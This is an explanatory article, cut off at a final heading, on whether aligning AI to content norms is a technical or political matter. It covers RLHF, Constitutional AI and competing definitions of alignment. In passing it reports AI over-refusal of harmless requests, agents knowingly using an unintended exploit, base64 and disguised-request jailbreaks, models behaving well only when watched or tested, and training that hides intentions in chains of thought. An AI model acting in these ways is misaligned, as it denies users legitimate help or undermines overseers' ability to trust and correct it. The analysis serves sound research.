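# Whether aligning AI models to societal values is a technical problem or a political one

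## What content norms are and how they get into a model

In artificial intelligence, alignment is the work of getting a system to do what people want. The term became common among researchers who worried that very capable future systems could do great damage by competently pursuing the wrong goal. AI companies now also use it for more everyday work, including stopping chatbots and image generators from insulting people or leaving them out.

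People disagree about whether content norms are part of alignment. Suppose a company trains its chatbot not to demean ethnic groups. You could say the company had a behaviour in mind and used training to make the model show it, which is what alignment researchers do. You could also say the company decided what its product may say, much as a broadcaster does, and then enforced the decision. Both descriptions fit, but the process has several stages, and people who disagree about it are often looking at different ones.

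### A joke and a doctor

A content norm is a rule about what a model may say or depict. The disputed norms mostly concern offence and the inclusion of social groups, and a single request can raise either issue.

In the case of offence, whether a chatbot refuses a joke about an ethnic group can depend on who is telling it, which suggests that chatbots have not learned a flat ban on such jokes. In *Investigating Counterfactual Unfairness in LLMs towards Identities through Humor*, Kim, Son and colleagues (2026) wrote 80 request templates that name who is telling a joke and whom it is about. They then swapped the two identities and compared the responses of five models from 2024 and 2025, none of which is still current. OpenAI's GPT-4o refused a White speaker's jokes about Black people 43.8 percentage points more often than the reverse. Even Grok 4, which the researchers included as a less censored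 model, showed a gap of 25 points. Some people will think the gap is right, because a joke at the expense of the weaker party does more harm. Kim and colleagues think it penalises people for who they are. The refusal rates alone do not establish whether anyone at the companies intended the gap.

A norm of inclusion matters, for example, when a user asks an image generator for a picture of "a doctor" without mentioning sex or ethnicity, because the picture still has to show somebody. Auditors use requests like this to find out whom a system draws by default. *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* (2026) tested 27 image systems with prompts for eight occupations, including "doctor", and some of its prompts left out the sex or the ethnic group. The pictures follow a pattern even if the developer does nothing to shape them. According to *Beyond the Prompt* (2025), a study of hospital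 professions in image models, "surgeon" typically produces mostly men and "nurse" often produces only women. Earlier work reviewed in *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) found that such pictures exaggerate existing disparities.

A developer could want pictures of doctors to match the sex and ethnic make-up of doctors in the user's country or worldwide, or to show every group equally often. No engineering result can determine which of these goals to choose. In 2024, Google suspended its Gemini chatbot's ability to generate pictures of people because of a failure with this kind of norm.

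### Three jobs

Serrano, Brumbaugh and Smith (2023) begin *Language Models*, a guide for lay readers, by noting that anyone building a machine must first decide what it should do and then write that decision down precisely. Writing it down is harder than it sounds, since even a program that sorts names alphabetically needs a rule for the apostrophe in O'Donnell. Language models add a further difficulty because their behaviour comes from training rather than line-by-line programming, and training may not produce what the specification describes.

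Aligning a model involves three separate jobs. Choosing the target means deciding how the model should behave and who gets to decide. Specifying the target means turning that decision into text, examples or scores that training can use. Instilling the target means getting the model to follow the specification, including in situations that training did not cover. Specifying a target is hard because a system can satisfy the specification without doing what its writers intended. Researchers call this the specification problem.

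### From a policy to a score

OpenAI publishes its policy on model behaviour in the Model Spec, which it announced in *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024). Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists "Avoid hateful content directed at protected groups" among the rules of the February 2025 version. Including that rule was a decision about how the model should behave. The company's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that anyone at OpenAI can propose changes and that people from across its departments approve them. Researchers and product, legal and communications staff all give input. The company concedes in the same post that intelligence alone does not settle trade-offs about ethics and values, so people would still have to make such decisions for a more intelligent model.

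The choice can also change. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) presented the February revision as a stronger commitment to "intellectual freedom" and attributed it to outside feedback and the company's own research. *SpecEval* (2025), which tests models against their makers' published specifications, reports another update in April.

Specification includes writing the rule down, and gaps show up quickly. OpenAI wants its model to go along with a user who asks for a roast, because that request overrides the default policy against abuse, but it doesn't want the model to express hatred of protected groups. Someone has to decide whether a mildly rude joke about an ethnic group is acceptable. For such borderline cases, the Model Spec includes short sample exchanges, most of them with one acceptable answer and one unacceptable one.

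Developers have to train a model to follow a written norm. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a widely used method, people compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their comparisons, and the developer trains the first model to produce answers that the second scores highly. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI did this with about 40 contractors. OpenAI's written instructions for evaluating answers defined harmlessness to include "not denigrating members of certain groups", and the rating form had a yes-or-no box labelled "Denigrates a protected class".

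Suppose a contractor must rank three answers to the joke request: a demeaning joke, a gentle one and a refusal. The definition of harmlessness does not settle the ranking, since the user did ask for the joke, so the ranking depends on the order of priorities. OpenAI told contractors to put helpfulness to the user first while they were producing training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. The demeaning joke might well win under the first instruction and would probably lose under the second. A line about priorities in a rater's manual therefore determines the target as much as the policy does, even though it looks like a detail of specification.

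Hiring also influences which norms a model learns. OpenAI selected contractors partly by how often they agreed with its own researchers about which texts were sensitive, with a soft cut-off at 75%. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that the procedure aligned the model to the preferences of a particular set of contractors and of the researchers who instructed them. Even the selected contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time.

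Their rankings become the comparison data. Each contractor ranked between four and nine answers to a request, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs in which one answer beat another. OpenAI used the pairs to train a reward model, a model that takes a request x and an answer y and returns a single number, r(x, y). Training adjusts the numbers so that they predict the contractors' choices:

P(rater prefers A to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

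If the two answers score the same, the predicted chance is 50%. A lead of one point raises it to 73%, and a lead of three points raises it to 95%. The target began as a sentence about hateful content and is now a scoring function.

All of this is still specification, but nobody can read through it and check it. The reward model learns from the contractors' choices, not their reasons. If every joke about an ethnic group in the data was demeaning, and contractors always ranked demeaning jokes lower, then "mentions an ethnic group" predicts the rankings as well as "demeans an ethnic group" does. Training a model on the reward model's scores can then produce over-refusal, in which the model declines a harmless request because it resembles a forbidden one. Ouyang and colleagues identified that risk when they considered training models to refuse.

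One remedy is to tie the scores more closely to the written rules. Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022), in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, gave DeepMind's chatbot Sparrow 23 rules, including one against stereotypes and other harmful generalisations about groups. They asked raters to try to get the chatbot to break one rule at a time, and recorded whether it did. They then trained a dedicated reward model to predict violations of each rule. Developers could therefore trace a low score to a particular rule, which they cannot do with a general preference score.

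### From a score to behaviour

Instilling begins when the developer trains the chatbot against the reward model. The chatbot writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the chatbot's parameters so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Leaving aside a term that preserves general language skill, the quantity that Ouyang and colleagues maximised was

r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) )

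Here π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives to the answer, and π₀(y|x) is the probability it gave before this stage. The second term penalizes the model for moving away from its earlier version, which limits how far it can go in producing strange text that a flawed score rates highly. The weight of this penalty, β, was set to 0.02.

A model that scores well in training may still behave differently elsewhere. OpenAI gives several reasons why its models depart from the Model Spec, including that training cannot cover every situation and that a model can produce the right outputs in training for unintended reasons. For example, a chatbot that has learned to avoid demeaning people and one that has learned to avoid certain words may behave alike in training but differ when a user asks for an affectionate joke about their own grandmother's village.

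Raters can judge whether a joke is offensive by looking at it alone, but they can't judge inclusion from one picture of a male doctor, because that norm concerns the mix across thousands of pictures. Glaese and colleagues found a similar problem in text. Their training worked on harms visible in a single answer, and it could amplify bias across many answers even while the chatbot followed its rules better. A developer who wants a model to follow the inclusion norm has to specify it over sets of outputs, which comparing answers one pair at a time does not do.

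### Training from written principles

Developers can also replace many of the human comparisons with a list of principles. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic developed this method in *Constitutional AI* (2022). First, the model answers provocative requests, criticises its answers against a principle and rewrites them, and the developer trains it on the rewritten versions. Then a model picks which of two answers better fits a principle. These choices replace the contractors' rankings on harm in training a reward model, which the developer then uses in reinforcement learning. People still supplied the comparisons on helpfulness.

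For the joke, the relevant principle might be to favour the response that is "least racist and sexist", which *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) reproduces from Anthropic's standard list. *C3AI* (2025) records another principle, about offence to people with a non-western education or background. The standard list also includes an instruction to avoid answers that are "too preachy", so a lecture about prejudice would not be ideal either. Under this method a model, instead of forty contractors, decides what counts as racist in a borderline joke, based on whatever it absorbed from its training text.

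The method makes the specification short enough to read, but developers still choose what goes in it. Bai and colleagues picked their principles in what they called a "fairly ad hoc" way for research purposes, and thought a wider group of people should redo them. They also argued that developers cannot avoid choosing some principles, even if those stay hidden.

In *Reducing Non-Normative Text Generation from Language Models*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2020) penalised a small language model whenever a classifier labelled its sentences as violating social norms. For some of their tests, the classifier had learned those norms from *Goofus & Gallant*, an American children's comic strip about a badly behaved boy and a well behaved one. They wrote no policy on behaviour, but by picking the comic they chose which norms to train towards. They identified these as the manners of western society when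 the strip was drawn, and described the work as value alignment.

### After training

Norms can also be added after training by a deployer, meaning whoever builds a product on the model. The deployer writes a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message. OpenAI divides its rules into hard ones, which no deployer or user can override, and defaults, which they can. A comedy app could use its system prompt to turn on insult humour, but it could not lift the rule on hateful content, which the 2025 version of OpenAI's rules placed among the hard ones. The deployer chooses a target and specifies it in a few lines of text, but relies on the model's maker to have trained the model to follow such instructions.

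Adding words to a prompt also changes what image generators produce. *Beyond the Prompt* found that phrases such as "corporate portrait" could move the share of men from as low as 20% to as high as 80%. A deployer who quietly adds wording to a request for a picture of a doctor can change who appears without retraining the model.

The last mechanism is the output filter, which checks an answer after the model has produced it and blocks or replaces it. Sparrow could do something similar by generating several answers and showing the user the one that its reward models rated best. Someone must choose what a filter should stop and specify where the line falls, but the filter doesn't change the model, which would still write the same joke if the filter were removed. A user who receives a refusal usually cannot tell whether training, a system prompt or a filter produced it, and often neither can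 those who argue about whether the refusal is "alignment".

### Two questions in dispute

People who argue over the word "alignment" are usually arguing about two independent questions at once: whether content norms are instances of the alignment problem, and whether calling them alignment does harm. Someone could think that a norm on offence is a valid case of alignment and still wish that companies would use another name for it.

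People disagree about whether content norms are a case of alignment. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who co-wrote OpenAI's 2022 paper, says that alignment is the technical problem of building systems that try to do what their designer wants, and that what a company then has them say is a separate decision. Others say that a norm on offence has to be specified and instilled like any other goal, and can go wrong in the same ways. A third view is that choosing the values is itself part of alignment, which makes alignment political from the start. *Sociotechnical Implications of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Information Access* (Mitra, Cramer and Gurevich, 2024) takes a political view of this kind, listing AI alignment among the mechanisms that concentrate power.

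The dilution claim is that applying the word "alignment" to content norms blurs its meaning and harms work on the problem it first named. For instance, people annoyed by timid chatbots could come to resent all alignment research. Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher who wrote a reply to Christiano, accepts that this could happen but expects a larger backlash if safety researchers dismiss work on bias and fairness, which he thinks they can learn from.

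## Whether the definition of alignment covers content norms

Researchers often argue from a definition of alignment when they ask whether it covers content norms, but their definitions differ. A model's refusal to tell a joke can count as an alignment success, a failure or neither, depending on the definition.

### Trying to do what the designer wants

In 2018, Christiano proposed a deliberately narrow definition of alignment, under which an AI system is aligned with a person if it is trying to do what that person wants. Researchers call this intent alignment. It concerns the system's motives, not its knowledge or skill. In Christiano's example, a human assistant who buys apples for someone who prefers oranges has made a mistake but is still aligned, because the assistant was trying to get what the person wanted. By the same reasoning, if a chatbot uses a word in a joke without knowing that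 it is a slur in the user's country, the problem is the chatbot's lack of information rather than its alignment.

In December 2022, in the post that prompted Casper's reply, Christiano applied the idea to what companies let their models say. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Alignment is the technical problem of building systems that try to do what their designers want.
2. A content norm is one of the many things a designer might want.
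3. Knowing how to make a system do what its designer wants doesn't tell the designer what to want.
4. So choosing a content norm is not part of alignment.

Christiano wrote that if researchers solved the technical problem, developers could decide whether their models produce sexual content or comment on current politics. Developers could make different choices, customers could use whichever AI they liked, and legislators could set limits. He has opinions about these decisions but doesn't think it is his business as an alignment researcher to push for them. His one exception is that developers should not deploy a system with a significant risk of killing everyone.

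Suppose one company wants its chatbot to refuse jokes that demean ethnic groups, and a rival wants its chatbot to tell them. If both chatbots are trying to do what their makers want, both are aligned by Christiano's definition, intent alignment. The definition doesn't determine which company has the better policy, and Christiano doesn't claim that it does.

However, the same post lists offensive output that the company did not want as an example of misalignment in existing systems, alongside ChatGPT's tendency to make up facts and then defend them. So if the first company's chatbot tells the demeaning joke despite the company's norm against it, that is an alignment failure, even though adopting the norm was not alignment work.

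The 2022 post calls current systems misaligned because they often *do* things their designers didn't want. This is a looser standard than the 2018 definition, which depends on what a system is *trying* to do. If a user tricks a chatbot into telling a demeaning joke, for example, the chatbot has done something its designer didn't want, but it may have been trying to follow the rule and failed to recognise the trick. Christiano admitted in 2018 that it is unclear how to apply words like "intention" to an AI. Ajeya Cotra's *"Aligned" shouldn't be a synonym for "good"* also focuses on motive, saying that perfect alignment means only that AI systems won't want to deliberately disregard what their designers intended. By that standard, much offensive output is bad performance rather than misalignment.

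There are now clearer cases of what Cotra has in mind. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) describes an incident that METR, which evaluates AI systems, investigated this year. AI agents carried out a hack they had recognised as unintended. One agent noted that the exploit was outside the intended scope, but that its peers were using the exploit and the task was otherwise impossible. A chatbot that falls for a trick question about ethnic jokes has not knowingly done something unintended.

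### Whose wishes, and when

Christiano's 2018 definition refers to an AI's operator, and his 2022 post refers to its designer. For many purposes the difference doesn't matter, but content norms cause arguments precisely when the people involved want different things. A model that refuses a user's request for a demeaning joke is aligned with the company and not with the user. If the user is on a comedy app, the app's developer has wishes too. Calling the refusal "aligned" is therefore incomplete without specifying whose wishes it follows.

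One solution is to define misalignment by the structure of the relationship instead of naming a person. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) borrows the principal-agent framework from economics, in which one person (the principal) delegates work to another (the agent). Misalignment then arises whenever the AI's objectives are mis-specified or the two sides have unequal information. This definition covers content norms, since a poorly worded rule against demeaning jokes is a mis-specified objective, but it is so broad that it covers nearly everything else too. Taken literally, the condition about information would apply even to a chatbot that refuses every such joke, because its developers can't see exactly why it refuses.

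Nobody can observe an intention directly, and Großmann points out that people can describe almost any harmful result as "unintended" afterwards if the relevant intention was not fixed beforehand. A company whose chatbot causes a scandal with a joke will say that it never wanted the joke, but it might never have formed a view if the joke had gone unnoticed. Großmann proposes judging a system against a target fixed in advance, much as negligence law judges people by what they could have known at the time. For content norms, this means that intent alignment gives a usable verdict only if the company has already specified its target well enough to cover the joke.

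### Aiming, and choosing where to aim

Some people who write about AI risk would rather replace the word "alignment" than define it. They propose "aimability" for getting an AI to do what its creator or user intends, whether or not that is good, and "goalcraft" for working out which goals lead to the best outcomes. They argue that any deliberate action involves having a goal and being able to steer towards it, and that people can study either without knowing much about the other, just as an engineer can design a car engine without deciding where the owner will drive. They conclude that these are two fields and that using one word for both misleads people. Content norms would fall under goalcraft.

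This is close to where Christiano draws the line, but the motive is almost the opposite. Christiano wanted to keep the technical problem separate from disputes about what models should say. The people who proposed "goalcraft" think that choosing goals is badly neglected because it has no name, and they worry that extremists will end up doing it. So agreeing on where to draw the line doesn't commit anyone to a view about which side matters more. Christiano accepted something similar. He originally defended his narrow definition partly by saying that broader ones include less urgent problems, but later said he shouldn't have made that argument, because it is bad to use a definition to promote or demote research.

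The split between choosing a goal and meeting it works well for extreme jokes. "Our chatbot will not demean ethnic groups" is a choice of goal, and a chatbot that demeans them anyway fails to meet it. The split works less well when a contractor has to rank a mildly rude joke against a refusal, because such rankings also help determine the goal.

An example from earlier research on bias shows how small these choices can be. Language software often represents words as lists of numbers, which pick up associations from the training text. Großmann recalls that a 2016 method for removing biased associations cut the link between "receptionist" and "female" but kept the one between "queen" and "female". The method could have removed either link equally well, so somebody had to judge that the first was a stereotype and the second was part of the word's meaning, and make similar judgements about other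 words.

One response to Cotra, in the discussion under *New blog Planned Obsolescence*, makes a related point in more technical language. An AI is "outer aligned" if the objective its developers train it on matches what they really want. The commenter agrees that "alignment" should not be a word for goodness in general, but thinks that the line between "generically good" and "outer aligned" is vague. That seems right for a norm like "don't demean people", which nobody can specify without some view about how people ought to treat each other. Still, a vague line can separate clear cases. Whether to allow ethnic jokes at all is plainly a choice of target, and whether a chatbot falls for a trick is plainly not. (Whether a target can be separated from the training method in a formal sense is another matter.)

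### Product customisation

Serrano and colleagues also separate content norms from the grander idea of giving machines human values, but their argument starts from the difficulty of the norms themselves. Social acceptability depends on context and is, in their words, "extremely subjective", so it is hard to turn into a task with data and a way of scoring the results. Even a developer who could make a model reflect any set of values would still have to choose one, and they quote the social scientist Alondra Nelson's observation that civilisations have been fighting over values for millennia. If there is no agreed set of human values to put into a model, a company can't be doing that when it makes its chatbot politer. Serrano and colleagues prefer to call these final adjustments "a kind of customization".

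This is surely the natural description of a comedy app that switches on insult humour, since nobody would say that its developers had discovered what humanity values. Companies have sometimes talked in similar terms. In the months after ChatGPT's launch, users complained that its answers were politically biased or offensive. OpenAI's *How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?* (2023) responded with plans for more user customisation and more public input.

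The description fits less well when deployers can't change a rule, such as OpenAI's rule on hateful content, because only OpenAI has customised anything. Serrano and colleagues note that only a few companies are equipped to do this kind of customisation. They also treat safeguards that block hateful content as part of "the larger 'alignment' process". They object to the idea that a company has encoded "human values", and this objection doesn't depend on reserving the word "alignment" for something else.

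A more suspicious version of the view concerns companies' motives for this work. The Gradient's *The Artificiality of Alignment* argues that revenue will always be at least one of the aims shaping OpenAI's technical decisions, whatever its staff sincerely believe. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026), which finds that "value alignment" has no agreed meaning, quotes the criticism that alignment work "often turns into product development in disguise".

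Companies may well choose inoffensive targets for commercial reasons, but that doesn't mean hitting those targets is a different technical problem. A drug company's desire for revenue doesn't change the chemistry it has to do. The criticism does cast doubt on whether making a product easier to sell is also progress toward preventing long-term harm.

### When the model breaks the norm

Scott Alexander thought that it hardly mattered whether the norm was a good one. In December 2022, soon after ChatGPT came out, he wrote on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, about a game that companies and journalists play with each new chatbot. The company tries to stop the chatbot from ever saying anything offensive, the journalists trick it into saying that it loves racism, and the company promises to do better. His argument can be put in four steps:

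1. OpenAI badly wanted its chatbot never to endorse racism, and it used the best techniques it had.
2. Users got the chatbot to do it anyway.
3. The people involved admitted that they had no better technique waiting for more capable AI systems.
4. So leading AI companies cannot control their AIs, and that is a problem whether or not anyone cares about offensive chatbots.

ChatGPT often failed in odd ways. It would explain how to hotwire a car if the user wrote the request in base 64, which encodes text as strings of letters and digits. Alexander also described an earlier project in which the AI safety organisation Redwood Research tried to train a story-writing model to leave out violence. Redwood had to find and penalise about 6,000 bad responses to halve the failure rate. Alexander guessed that another 6,000 might halve it again. If so, the rate would never reach zero, and getting it from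 one failure in a hundred to fewer than one in ten thousand would take seven halvings, or about 42,000 examples.

Every step of Alexander's argument would still hold if the norm were about the colour blue instead of racism. If OpenAI had tried equally hard to stop ChatGPT from mentioning blue, and users had found equally silly ways around the ban, the failure would be just as worrying, but nobody would conclude that avoiding blue is one of the goals of alignment. The argument therefore supports the claim that enforcing a content norm is alignment work, but it doesn't show which norms to have. Alexander and Christiano agree on this point, and the argument counts only against people who want to exclude content norms entirely.

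Millière (2023), in *The Alignment Problem in Context*, gives a reason to think that a norm's content has little effect on whether users can get around it. Language models can pick up a new task from instructions and examples in the prompt, without further training. This makes them versatile, but Millière argues that it also leaves them open to prompts that lead them away from their norms. Developers can't remove the weakness without losing much of what makes the models useful. If he is right, a rule against racist jokes and a rule against helping with weapons are vulnerable for the same reason.

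The comparison with the colour blue leaves out two differences. "Demeaning" is hard to specify, unlike "blue". What counts as acceptable speech also changes over the decades, whereas a ban on killing everyone has been much more stable. Großmann adds that widely used AI systems may change the attitudes that people later judge them by. So content norms are a poor model for goals that are easy to state but hard to enforce, though they may be a good model for a goal like "act in humanity's interest", which is at least as vague and contested as "don't be offensive".

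The other difference is that enforcing a norm on offence can force a developer to make further choices. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of ChatGPT avoiding the fact that men are taller than women on average, apparently because the question sounded like the start of something offensive. Alexander expected careless training to move the chatbot in a circle from one fault to another, because penalising unhelpful answers would produce more false ones and penalising false answers would produce more offensive ones. Somebody then has to decide how much accuracy to give up to avoid offence, which is a fairly important policy question even though it comes up while engineers are trying to fix a bug.

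Millière includes both kinds of question in alignment, which he divides into a normative part, choosing the norms, and a technical part, steering the system by them. The problem arises for any system that is flexible enough for people to steer and could pose notable risks if they didn't, which includes chatbots but not pocket calculators. Chatbots act by producing text, so they need norms of speech, including civility. Millière thinks choosing these norms is easier than choosing goals for a vastly more capable AI, because developers need only a simple set that most people can accept, not the best possible values. This is plausible for vicious jokes but less so for gentle jokes about the village someone's family comes from, because people may disagree about whether those are acceptable.

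### Whether success with jokes predicts anything

Alexander didn't think that success in preventing offensive jokes would be good news about preventing more dangerous behaviour, even if both are hard to prevent for the same reason. He expected OpenAI to fix its embarrassing outputs eventually by finding examples and training the model against them, but he thought this method would fail on an AI smart enough to behave well while someone is watching and badly later. ChatGPT in 2022 couldn't do that, so its polite answers weren't strategic.

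The possibility of pretending makes success much less informative than failure. To use made-up numbers, suppose you think there is a 50% chance that a training method would work on a system capable of deceiving its trainers. A method that would work passes a test on offensive jokes 95% of the time, and one that wouldn't still passes 80% of the time, because a deceptive system has reason to pass. By Bayes' rule, a pass raises your estimate only to about 54%, while a failure lowers it to 20%.

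*Six Thoughts on AI Safety* treats results on current models as informative, doubting that safety methods with no sign of working on these models will work on future ones. But *Product Alignment is not Superintelligence Alignment* (2026) warns that making Anthropic's Claude friendly is not the same as making it safe to build a superintelligence. Großmann cites a 2026 experiment in which models trained on texts describing evaluation procedures refused harmful prompts more often on safety benchmarks, which suggests that a model's awareness of being tested can inflate its score.

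Some writers define the alignment problem in a way that mostly excludes today's chatbots. In his notes *What is it to solve the alignment problem*, Joe Carlsmith doesn't assume that a solution requires AI systems that are "aligned" in the usual sense, and in a later version he limits the discussion to full-blown superintelligences. Under a definition like that, whether a chatbot tells a racist joke or politely refuses is not a matter of alignment.

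Casper is more hopeful that lessons from current AI problems will carry over to catastrophic risk. He expects work on self-driving cars to produce better techniques for making systems reliable, and work on recommender systems to produce better ways to infer what people truly want. He expects discriminatory AI to lead to laws that define harm and give people recourse, and to a bureaucracy that might later slow the release of dangerous systems. So although Casper defends the link between bias and catastrophic risk, he expects the lessons from bias to be largely political.

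### Three ideals under one word

It is unclear which of these definitions people mean when they say "alignment". Grietzer and Jha identified six problems that go by the name in *The Problem With the Word 'Alignment'* (2024). In *Position: 'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026) reduce the list to three ideals and argue that they compete. They first observe that alignment is a relation between two things, so a definition has to say what people are aligning and to what.

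Under *task reliability*, alignment means that a model's measurable behaviour matches its developer's intentions. A model is misaligned insofar as its output falls short of the most competent output possible. Jha and colleagues put OpenAI's 2022 paper on human feedback in this category because it described models that produce toxic, untruthful or unhelpful text as "not aligned with their users". A joke that fails because its punchline makes no sense would also count as misaligned under this definition, but not under Christiano's.

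*Social judiciousness* means aligning an AI system, as people use it, to a standard other than the developer's wishes. The system is misaligned if its output creates, perpetuates or worsens an undesirable trend in society. A chatbot that spreads stereotyped jokes can fail this standard even if its developer wanted the jokes. Jha and colleagues also mention complaints about "woke biases" under this heading, so people who find chatbots too offensive and people who find them too timid can both appeal to it.

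*Takeover avoidance* means aligning a future, highly capable AI to goals that don't lead it to seize control from people. Demeaning jokes are irrelevant to this, unless training a model on them also changes its behaviour in other contexts.

Progress on one ideal can set back another partly because people fear different things. People who worry about social harm may want models to make up fewer facts, since false claims spread, while those who worry about AI takeover may object that this makes models more competent without making them safer. A model that better understands its own situation could be better at scheming against its overseers or deliberately underperforming on their tests.

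The ideals also differ in how much behaviour somebody has to check. Write D(a) for "the model does a" and W(a) for "the developer wants the model to do a". Then consider two requirements:

- for every a, D(a) → W(a): whatever the model does is wanted;
- for every a, ¬W(a) → ¬D(a): whatever is unwanted, the model doesn't do.

These are logically equivalent, but in practice people test them on different ranges of cases. A developer can check whether a chatbot writes good wedding roasts by reading a few hundred of them. To check that it never demeans anyone, the developer would have to consider everything it might say to anybody. A model can therefore improve on the task while getting worse in ways no one listed. Jha and colleagues point to OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, which were stronger at reasoning tasks but made up facts more often than GPT-4.5 on one test.

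Their most relevant example for content norms concerns chains of thought, the reasoning that some models write out before they answer. A developer might train a model to keep offensive or otherwise undesirable content out of this reasoning. The training may teach the model to hide its intentions while leaving the bad behaviour intact, even though it could look like progress on content norms. That would make it harder to catch a deceptive model by reading its reasoning.

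Jha and colleagues answer three objections. One is that a single broad concept could cover all three ideals. They reply that this is impossible if a measure can advance one ideal and damage another. This seems hasty, because doctors have a single concept of health even though its parts can conflict, as when a medicine helps the heart and harms the kidneys. Jha and colleagues are more convincing when they deny that the dispute is purely about values. Almost nobody wants an AI takeover, so people who give it low priority mostly do so because they think it is unlikely, which is a disagreement about facts.

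Another objection is that the ideals rarely conflict in practice. Jha and colleagues accept that some projects, such as filtering training data, serve all of them, but note that an outside auditor can easily test for the wrong thing, such as whether a model can copy itself when the client is worried about demographic bias. They say that anyone who thinks the ideals are broadly complementary needs to argue for it. The same could be asked of people who think conflict is common, and the last objection is roughly that the paper has no data to show this. Jha and colleagues reply that researchers need clear concepts before they can measure anything, and suggest measuring how far attempts to reduce made-up facts also increase abilities relevant to scheming. That reply is reasonable, but it means they have shown that the ideals can conflict, not how often they do. For norms on offence, the chain-of-thought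 example is the only direct conflict they describe.

### Three cases

Three versions of the joke show how the definitions differ in practice. In the first, a company makes its chatbot refuse every joke about any ethnic group, and the chatbot obeys, though most of the public thinks the rule is silly. In the second, the company and the public both want no demeaning jokes, but the chatbot tells one when a user disguises the request. In the third, the company has said only "don't demean people", and the chatbot tells a mild joke that reasonable people disagree about.

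Most of the definitions count the disguised request as a failure of alignment, at least under some conditions. They differ much more on the unpopular rule, because only some of them include the choice of a norm. Examples can't show which definition is correct, and Christiano never claimed that his was. He said in 2018 that he had no strong view about whether "alignment" should refer to his problem, but that the problem needed its own name.

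| What "alignment" means | Unpopular norm, followed | Wanted norm, broken | Vague norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent alignment | Aligned with the company | Misaligned if the model wasn't trying to comply; otherwise a mistake | Aligned if the model made an honest guess at what the company wanted |
| Aimability | Well aimed; any fault lies in the choice of goal | Misaligned | No clear verdict until someone settles the goal |
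| Choosing and steering together | Misaligned if people cannot reasonably accept the norm | Misaligned | The choice of norms is unfinished |
| Principal-agent definition | Depends on whether the company or the public is the principal | Misaligned if a poor specification or unequal information caused it | Misaligned, because the objective is mis-specified |
| Task reliability | Aligned | Misaligned | Depends on what the developer intended |
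| Social judiciousness | Misaligned only if the refusals worsen a social trend | Misaligned if the jokes worsen a social trend | Judged by its social effects, whatever the rule says |
| Takeover avoidance | Not misaligned | Not misaligned on this evidence | Not misaligned |

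## Whether the wider use of the word has done harm

You can ask whether companies' use of "alignment" has done damage without first deciding what the word ought to mean. The dilution claim is that the word had a narrower meaning, that companies stretched it, and that people then became confused, turned against alignment research or drifted towards easier problems. Some parts of this claim could be true and others false.

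*OpenAI's Alignment Plan is not S.M.A.R.T*, a critique posted soon after ChatGPT's launch, makes the bluntest argument for a narrow definition of alignment. It says that if a model keeps giving toxic and biased answers, "this is not misalignment", because the goal of alignment is that AI does not kill everyone. This position is stricter than Christiano's, since it implies that a chatbot that tells a demeaning joke against its maker's wishes hasn't failed at alignment.

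### What the word used to mean

Christiano almost certainly wrote the long reply to the critique, since its writer describes switching from "AI control" to "AI alignment" in 2017 and moving a blog to match. He denied that "alignment" had ever meant only that AI doesn't kill everyone. He first saw the word in "value alignment", which the computer scientist Stuart Russell used for matching an AI's goals to the values of the human race. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose staff worry about extinction, then called a smarter-than-human system "aligned" if it reliably pursued beneficial goals. They had earlier called their subject "Friendly AI" and wanted a more neutral-sounding name.

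MIRI's co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, gave the widest definition. He used "AI alignment" for all research on building sufficiently advanced AIs so that running them "produces good outcomes in the real world". Christiano thought this was a terrible definition because practically anything might count. Research on bias, for instance, would count if it improved an advanced AI's effects on the world. Yudkowsky, one of the people most worried about extinction, had therefore proposed a meaning broad enough to include content norms.

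MIRI and Yudkowsky were defining alignment for very capable systems, though, not for ordinary chatbots. The critic conceded that the word had never referred only to extinction, but maintained that discussions of alignment on the forum LessWrong had usually been about extinction. The critic then retreated to the weaker claim that some of what OpenAI calls alignment is not alignment.

OpenAI's 2022 paper on human feedback applied the word "alignment" to a commercial product. Ouyang and colleagues defined it by the user's intentions, both explicit ones, such as having an instruction followed, and implicit ones, such as having the model stay truthful and not be biased or toxic. This definition makes some content norms part of alignment by assuming that users want them. That is a fair assumption about a customer who asks for a polite email and gets an insult. But a user who asks for a demeaning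 joke has no implicit wish for the model to refuse, so the norm has to come from somebody else.

The paper's trained models, called InstructGPT, improved more at following instructions and making fewer things up than at meeting content norms. When told to be respectful, they produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3, the model OpenAI started from, but they did not improve significantly on two standard tests of bias.

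*Alignment vs. Safety, part 2*, a recent post by a researcher who works on preventing human extinction from AI, explains why the word then spread. GPT-3 could do many tasks but needed indirect prompts. To get the French for "apple", a user might type a list of other fruits with their translations and let the model continue it. Training a model to follow instructions made such prompts unnecessary, so a problem that most AI researchers had dismissed became a practical part of building products. They began to use "alignment" for getting language models to do what people want, which is a looser standard than intent alignment.

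Surveys of the field recorded the effects of this wider use. *Large Language Model Alignment* (2023) found no consensus on a definition of alignment, although it noted that the term still suggested highly capable agents. *AI Safety in Generative AI Large Language Models* (2024) described alignment as "changing and expanding over time". By 2026, *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* listed toxic speech, made-up facts and agents taking unauthorised actions as harms that people in AI safety often call "the alignment problem". Most of the 94 papers on value alignment annotated for that study did not define values.

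The meaning of "alignment" changed mainly in which systems people applied the word to. The range of goals it covered had been vague for years before any company used it to describe a polite chatbot.

### How researchers use it now

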